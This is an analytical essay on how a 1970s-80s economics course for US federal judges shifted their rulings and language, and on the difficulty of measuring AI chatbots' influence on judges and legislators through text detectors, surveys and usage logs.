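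The main comparison includes only judges who attended at some point, because those who never did were already following a different trend. When they attended depended partly on luck. From 1977 until the late 1980s, the course had more applicants than places, and organisers admitted people in the order they applied, so later applicants had to wait for another session. Older judges tended to attend earlier, but the appointing president's party did not predict the date.

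The method also works only if judges hear similar cases before and after the course. Courts are supposed to ensure this by assigning cases at random, but *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (Chilton and Levy, 2015) found non-random panels in four of the appeals courts. Ash and colleagues obtained similar results when they excluded those four courts.

To measure economic language in judges' opinions, the researchers started with terms typical of law and economics, such as "transaction costs" and "deterrence". Judges rarely use those exact terms, so the researchers used word embeddings to find others that appear in similar contexts. An opinion could then score highly for economic reasoning without containing any term on the original list.

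### What changed after the course

The table gives the estimated changes within about six years of attending for appeals judges and five for trial judges.

| Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeals opinions | +0.36 SD | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Appeals votes against labour and environmental agencies | +16 points | 3 to 29 |
| Conservative appeals votes in cases unrelated to economics | +6 points | −9 to 20 |
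| Convicted defendants sent to prison, all crimes | +6 points | 1 to 12 |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison, drug crimes only | +5 points | −5 to 15 |

The course had no detectable effect on several things it should not have changed, which is a kind of placebo test. The judges' opinions did not come to resemble law journal articles in general, and they contained no more statistical language than before. The estimate for votes in cases unrelated to economics is small, but its interval is wide. Ash and colleagues suggest that the weaker result for drug crimes reflects the influence of lecturers such as Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs. The evidence for this is thin, because the estimate for drug crimes is only three points below the eight-point estimate for other crimes, and that difference could easily be chance.

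The size of the regulatory effect is puzzling. According to the paper's summary statistics, 87 per cent of all votes in these cases went against the agencies, which would leave room for a rise of only 13 points. Either the judges who attended started well below that average or the label is reversed.

Including all later years reduced the estimated effect on language to 0.03 SD but left the effect on regulatory votes at 17 points. Colleagues in the comparison group took the same course later and caught up, so the design cannot measure long-run effects well, and the drop in the language effect does not necessarily mean that judges forgot their economics.

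### How far the objections reach

The most serious objection is self-selection, since judges who were already becoming more conservative may have chosen to attend. In most versions of the analysis, judges had begun to turn against the regulatory agencies in the three years before they took the course. This earlier shift disappears when the researchers allow each judge a separate trend, but they concede that they cannot rule out self-selection. They found no such earlier shift in the use of economics language. Both results hold when each judge has equal weight in each year, but not when every case has equal weight.

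The court-and-year term removes any influence that other conservative legal movements had on everyone on a court at once, but not influences on particular judges. The centre kept sending its former students material and inviting them to events, and the Republican appointees among them were more likely than others to join the Federalist Society. The estimates therefore include the effects of attendance and whatever it led to, and may include the effects of some of what led judges to attend.

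The courses' effect on judges' language becomes statistically insignificant when the comparison group includes judges who never attended. Ash and colleagues think those judges were learning economics elsewhere. Measuring a popular chatbot's influence on officials would present the same difficulty, because officials who never used it would still read briefs and reports by people who did.

In the summary of their 2022 version, Ash and colleagues also reported laxer antitrust enforcement and more conservative decisions in economics-related cases generally, but they left both findings out of the 2024 summary. The short-run antitrust analysis had only about 100 cases, too few to show whether the donors got what Manne had advertised to them.

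Ash and colleagues estimate that the programme could account for a tenth of the rise in judicial conservatism:

0.05 (effect on conservative votes) × 0.4 (share of judges who attended) = 0.02, out of a total rise of 0.2

However, the 0.05 has a standard error of 0.07, so the estimated share of the rise ranges from below zero to almost two fifths. The calculation also leaves out any influence trained judges had on others through their rulings.

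### The precedents came first

That influence may have been large. By 2005, judges who had taken the course had written the lead opinion in 28,720 appeals decisions, and later appeals decisions had cited those opinions more than 300,000 times. In one such opinion, from 1993, E. Grady Jolly rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's plan for an alternative water supply after groundwater contamination, partly to deter the agency from unrestrained spending. Courts have since cited the case over 200 times. Ordinary legal practice locks in the influence, because a precedent binds later judges even if they have never heard of Manne.

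Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) published the final study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* half a century after the first course. Much of that delay was avoidable. In decisions up to 1986 alone, the effect on regulatory votes is already 2.3 standard errors from zero, and the effect on language is 2.6. The software for measuring language did not exist then, but anyone could have counted votes. An analyst in 1987 would not have known which judges would attend later, though the institute's waiting list would have included some of them.

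The analyst would also have needed to know who had attended and when. Henry Butler, a former director of the centre, published a list of names in 1999. Ash and colleagues found the years by writing to the centre and by checking annual reports obtained through freedom-of-information requests. They had one combined list for 1984 and 1985, so they assigned everyone on it to 1984. The study depends on this modest attendance record, dated rulings and the random assignment of cases.

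### Traces of AI in official writing

American judges still issue dated rulings, and courts still assign most cases at random. The economics courses had an attendance list, but nobody keeps a similar list of officials who consult AI systems, so researchers have looked for signs of AI use in official texts.

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a program on parliamentary texts from before ChatGPT and on AI-written versions of them. They applied it to 4,209 written statements from the British Parliament and 13,565 motions from the Swedish one. The share of British statements with at least one paragraph that looked AI-written rose from 2.4 per cent in 2021 to 15.5 per cent in early 2026. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so the 2.4 per cent is a rate of false alarms, and allowing for it leaves about 13 per cent.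 In Sweden, the share of motions that looked AI-written as a whole rose from 0.03 to 6.5 per cent in four years. None of the texts disclosed AI use, although non-binding guidelines from the Inter-Parliamentary Union recommend labelling it.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that the share of AI-assisted text in United Nations press releases grew from 3.1 per cent in early 2023 to 13.7 per cent by late 2024.

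Simpler markers are harder to interpret. In *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, Czuma (2026) counted unspaced em dashes, which many readers associate with AI, in 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. Their frequency barely changed from 2021 to 2024, then almost doubled in 2025. It rose in both continuing and new offices, but a new Congress took office that January, and continuing offices can hire new writers. The study also failed a check that Czuma had set in advance, because too many dashes from standard headings remained in the text, though later tests suggest that these do not explain the rise.

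PoliticsHome counted the phrase "I rise to speak", which a Labour MP regards as a sign of ChatGPT, in British parliamentary debates. It appeared 227 times in the first eight months of 2023, 131 times in the same months of 2024 and 601 times in 2025 up to the time of the count. The general election of July 2024 interrupted that year's debates and brought in many new MPs, so part of the jump may be unrelated to AI.

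Like the research on "delve", these studies measure wording rather than opinion. An MP can ask a chatbot to write up a position they have held for 20 years. Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* reports that the parliamentary study found no significant differences between parties, which doesn't suggest a political direction or rule one out. To find a shift in positions, researchers would have to compare the same members' votes or arguments before and after they began using AI. Even then, they would lack random assignment, because politicians choose what to speak about.

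### The missing attendance list

Courts have only a fragmentary record of AI use. The most informative parts come from judges who include their queries in their opinions, because readers can see which system they used and on which question. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a case in which the majority and the dissent cited competing ChatGPT answers on whether the danger of a hot car is common knowledge. Other uses come to light by accident. PYMNTS reports that two judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors.

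Even a careful judge may not know how much AI text passes through the office. Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports a warning that student externs have learned to write with AI and may assume that judges allow it. The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025 but declined to share it with Bloomberg Law. AI text also comes from outside the office, since about one in five complaints filed without a lawyer contains some, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. A judge who quotes such a complaint could set off an AI detector without having used a chatbot.

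Britain publishes some records of government AI tools. *Parlex*, an entry from the technology department (DSIT), describes both an AI system that searches parliamentary debates and how staff did the work before. Researchers can learn from such records that a tool exists, but they would also need to know which officials used it and from what date.

### What an early warning would cost

A confidential survey is the most direct way to ask about both AI use and opinion. Jaitley and colleagues sent one to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60 per cent had used an AI tool in their work, and 22 per cent used one at least weekly. The most common use was legal research (30 per cent). Only 1.8 per cent, or about two judges, reported using AI to draft court documents, according to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their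 Work* (2026). With two surveys of this size, researchers could reliably detect only large changes, because two standard errors of the difference would be about 13 points. Judges who are uneasy about their AI use may be less likely to reply.

To detect opinion drift, the survey would have to use the same fictional cases and the same judges every year. A leaked answer could threaten judicial independence, because it could look like a promise about a real case and give a party grounds to demand another judge. Judges in a small group are also hard to keep anonymous. Only six appeals judges replied to the 2025 survey, and a judge's court, age and appointing president might be enough to identify them. Because one of the researchers was a federal judge, the university team that ran the survey gave the other authors only totals and answers without identifying details.

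Analysing texts and rulings needs no cooperation and can cover years before anyone was suspicious. But rulings accumulate slowly. The 16-point estimate for regulatory votes came from 2,639 votes. If precision improves with the square root of the number of votes, a four-point effect would need about 30,000 votes to reach two standard errors. Appeals judges cast only about 20,000 votes in such cases between 1970 and 2005. Changes in language might be detectable sooner, since every opinion provides some evidence, but they would show only that wording had changed.

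Text analysis can also expose or wrongly accuse individuals. A false-alarm rate of 2.4 per cent has little effect on a trend, but in 2021 it meant flagging about 18 British statements that people had written themselves. The University of Texas School of Law's *AI Unmasks Unsigned Supreme Court Opinions* (2025) describes a program that identified the author of signed opinions correctly 91 per cent of the time. Its makers then applied it to unsigned opinions, including the ruling that decided the 2000 presidential election, although a court may leave an opinion unsigned in order to speak as an institution. Similar software could publicly rank judges by suspected AI influence, and politicians could use the rankings to attack rulings they dislike.

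Logs of AI use would come closest to replacing the attendance list. Full logs would be the most intrusive, because a judge's questions to a chatbot can reveal doubts and tentative conclusions before a ruling. Scher (2026), in *Beyond Words*, argues that relying on a chatbot may amount to improper *ex parte* communication, a private exchange about a case that the parties have no chance to answer. If that view prevails, judges may avoid creating logs because they could be used as evidence of misconduct.

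A less intrusive version could follow the study of Manne's course, for which Ash and colleagues needed the year each judge attended, but not the judge's notes or conversations with the lecturers. A court could record when each judge's office gained access to an AI tool and which version it had, without keeping any questions or answers. It could give judges access in a random order, which would give researchers a better comparison than Manne's waiting list did. An independent archive could hold the dates and release only group results, so neither the government nor the parties to a case could look up a particular judge.

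Such a log would cover only the court's own tools. In the 2025 survey, 38 per cent of judges used AI at least weekly outside work, and those who used it more in private also tended to use it more in their judicial work. A judge who disliked being recorded could ask the same question through a personal account.
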